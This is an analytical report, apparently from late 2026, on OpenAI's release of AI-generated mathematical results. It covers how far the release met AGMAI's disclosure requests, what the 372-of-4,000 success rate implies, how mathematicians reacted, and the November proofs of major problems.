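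| Cite related work and write readable papers | Partly met | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases | OpenAI |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Not met | Used its own on GitHub, while looking for a community-hosted one | OpenAI |
| Record later changes | Met | Keeps a public revision log | OpenAI |
| Fund the work of understanding the results | Partly met | Pledged $5 million | EconoTimes |

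Some of the requests marked "partly met" came much closer to being met than others. AGMAI allows a company to publish before it has a formal proof if the company says clearly what the computer has checked, and Fortnow could mark which groups had a Lean proof in the repository. By contrast, OpenAI supplied prompts and reasoning for only ten results.

OpenAI had only a week between the recommendations and the release, which may explain the weak citations and the choice of repository. The short time doesn't explain the missing prompts, which OpenAI only had to keep and publish.

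### What 372 out of 4,000 says about the model

The model made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems it tried and fully solved about 6 per cent.

Even these percentages are uncertain, because OpenAI counts its successes in groups of related results, and the 4,000 problems may include several versions of the same question. If so, one group could account for several problems, and the true success rate would be higher. Google DeepMind's figures for Erdős problems had a similar complication, since its nine successes covered only seven problems.

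Leech and colleagues call the result "insanely impressive", but contrast it with the 45 per cent rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. It's more likely that the earlier problems were easier, or that OpenAI had selected them more carefully, than that the model became five times worse.

The figures also can't show that the other 3,600 or so problems are beyond the model, because the standard procedure was so brief. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra several tries at the same Erdős conjectures, and the model solved two of them only once each in three attempts. If, as an extreme case, the October model tried each problem once and all 372 successes came from problems it solves one time in three, then about 1,100 of the 4,000 problems were within its reach and it missed about 740 by chance. More computing would raise the number further. The model's success with the zeta function suggests that OpenAI could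 already do better than the standard three hours' work when it cared enough about a problem.

The professor choosing thesis problems can now roughly estimate the risk to her students. If her five problems are typical of the 4,000 and independent of each other, the model has about a 26 per cent chance of fully solving at least one and about a 39 per cent chance of making at least some progress on one. The risk is probably higher than this, because Leech and colleagues describe OpenAI's 4,000 as major open problems, and a sensible thesis problem is easier.

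A list of the failures would help her much more than the estimate, but OpenAI released what it called "statistics about the number of attempted problems". OpenAI must have had a list of the problems in some form, because somebody had to give them to the model.

### Anger, admiration and unpaid reading

The Association for Human Mathematics published the harshest response the day after the release, and Tao reposted it on his blog. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", the association wrote. It called the release of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Tao's repost may be the source of the later report that he had joined a call for a boycott, although the repost alone doesn't show that he signed the statement.

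The association also accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the group's central premise, that companies should not run such tests at all. But AGMAI wrote its other requests for companies that test anyway, so OpenAI could reject the first request and still truthfully say it had used the others.

AGMAI had said before the release that it has no power to make decisions at any company, and that a company that takes its advice remains responsible for what it does. OpenAI's mention of the group therefore doesn't mean that AGMAI approved of the release.

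The association denies that the release advances mathematics. This is hard to accept for the zeta function result, which has a checked proof and had already led to follow-up work by 10 October. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The association's objection makes more sense if progress means that people understand more, since a manuscript that nobody has read hasn't yet added to anyone's understanding. Full disclosure would not satisfy the association, because it objects to the work itself as well as the missing records.

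Other reactions were more mixed. More than three dozen mathematicians spoke to The Verge, and Signal Desk reports that they used words such as "overwhelming", "surreal" and "unprecedented", any of which could express delight or despair. Signal Desk itself thinks that some of the results look brilliant, but that other people bear the burden of checking them.

Fortnow's index is an example of the work left to readers. It covers 103 of the 372 groups, sorts them by subject, links to the papers, and marks each group that has a Lean proof. OpenAI had supplied its own catalogue, but specialists still needed a shorter list of what to read first in their field.

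### "Raw research data"

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and a different way of releasing them. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* says that such manuscripts are best understood as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to make sense of the results. The experts advised three different release strategies.

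One result is about the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment of length one in every direction. Another is about whether quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, is mathematically well defined.

The third shows that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, and it illustrates why a shepherd might be useful. The hypothesis is about puzzles with n yes-or-no choices and many rules, each involving at most three of the choices. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps, which for 100 choices is about 10³⁰. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but the hypothesis was that no method can reduce it below some fixed fraction of n. If the hypothesis is false, the exponent can be reduced below any fixed fraction of n. The puzzles might still be hard, because a method that took 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis,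 but for large puzzles it would still take more steps than any fixed power of n.

Computer scientists have used this hypothesis for years to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithm. All those arguments have now lost their main assumption. Somebody has to check which conclusions have other support and which problems might have faster algorithms. One group of specialists can do that more efficiently than hundreds of people working separately.

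The new approach answers some of the criticism of the October release, because experts start organising the reading before the rest of the field has to deal with it. It is less clear that this is what AGMAI meant by "organic and community led" work, since OpenAI chose whom to ask. But the experts apparently had real influence, because otherwise they would probably not have ended up with three different strategies.

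Calling the manuscripts data also strengthens the case for disclosure. In September, Peter Woit had compared mathematicians who use AI agents to experimenters, and OpenAI's wording applies the same comparison to its own work. Scientists who publish experimental data describe how they collected it and which runs they left out, because readers need that information to interpret the data. For the October release, that would mean publishing all the prompts and a list of the roughly 3,600 problems without a result.

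### Accounts of methods, and wider access

OpenAI started a science blog on 15 November. *Our new blog for science* promises methods that other researchers can adapt, including how to check the work and "where a method falls short". The blog could become a good source of the false starts that Tao wants to see. But the promise covers how scientists use OpenAI's models, and doesn't commit the company to reporting its own failures with internal models.

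An early post describes how GPT-6 Astra helped turn an idea about the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, into a detailed proof. Because Astra is a public model, other physicists can try the same approach.

The next day, OpenAI expanded its free programme for researchers to 200,000 people, twice as many as it had announced in August, according to OpenAI's *Science* news page. This partly meets AGMAI's request for equitable access, and would meet more of it if the programme included the models that OpenAI tests on open problems before anyone else can use them.

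### Riemann, Euler and Navier–Stokes in November

The largest results of November, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came from work with Anthropic's models. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge also released a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations. Tao reported in a post that month that AI had helped heavily with both fluid proofs and that both have computer-checkable versions.

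These two proofs have named mathematicians as authors, unlike OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript. Readers know who to ask about a difficult step, and the authors can give talks. If the authors fully understand their proofs, AGMAI's requests for prompts, reasoning and failed attempts don't apply, even though AI did much of the work.

This means, oddly, that a company that releases a minor theorem no one has read should publish its prompts, but mathematicians who use AI to solve one of the most famous problems in the subject need not. Woit's proposal would treat both alike. Buckmaster would have particular reason to support it, since he spent September trying to find out when OpenAI had written its first prompt.

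Axios had already reported that an unreleased version of Claude made a major improvement on decades-old work related to the Riemann hypothesis. A full account of what the proof took would therefore include the earlier attempts as well as the cost of the final run. By November, OpenAI's 199-page paper on the zeta function had also been public for weeks. A model working on the full hypothesis could have learned from that paper, so the ideas in the proof may have come from two rival companies.
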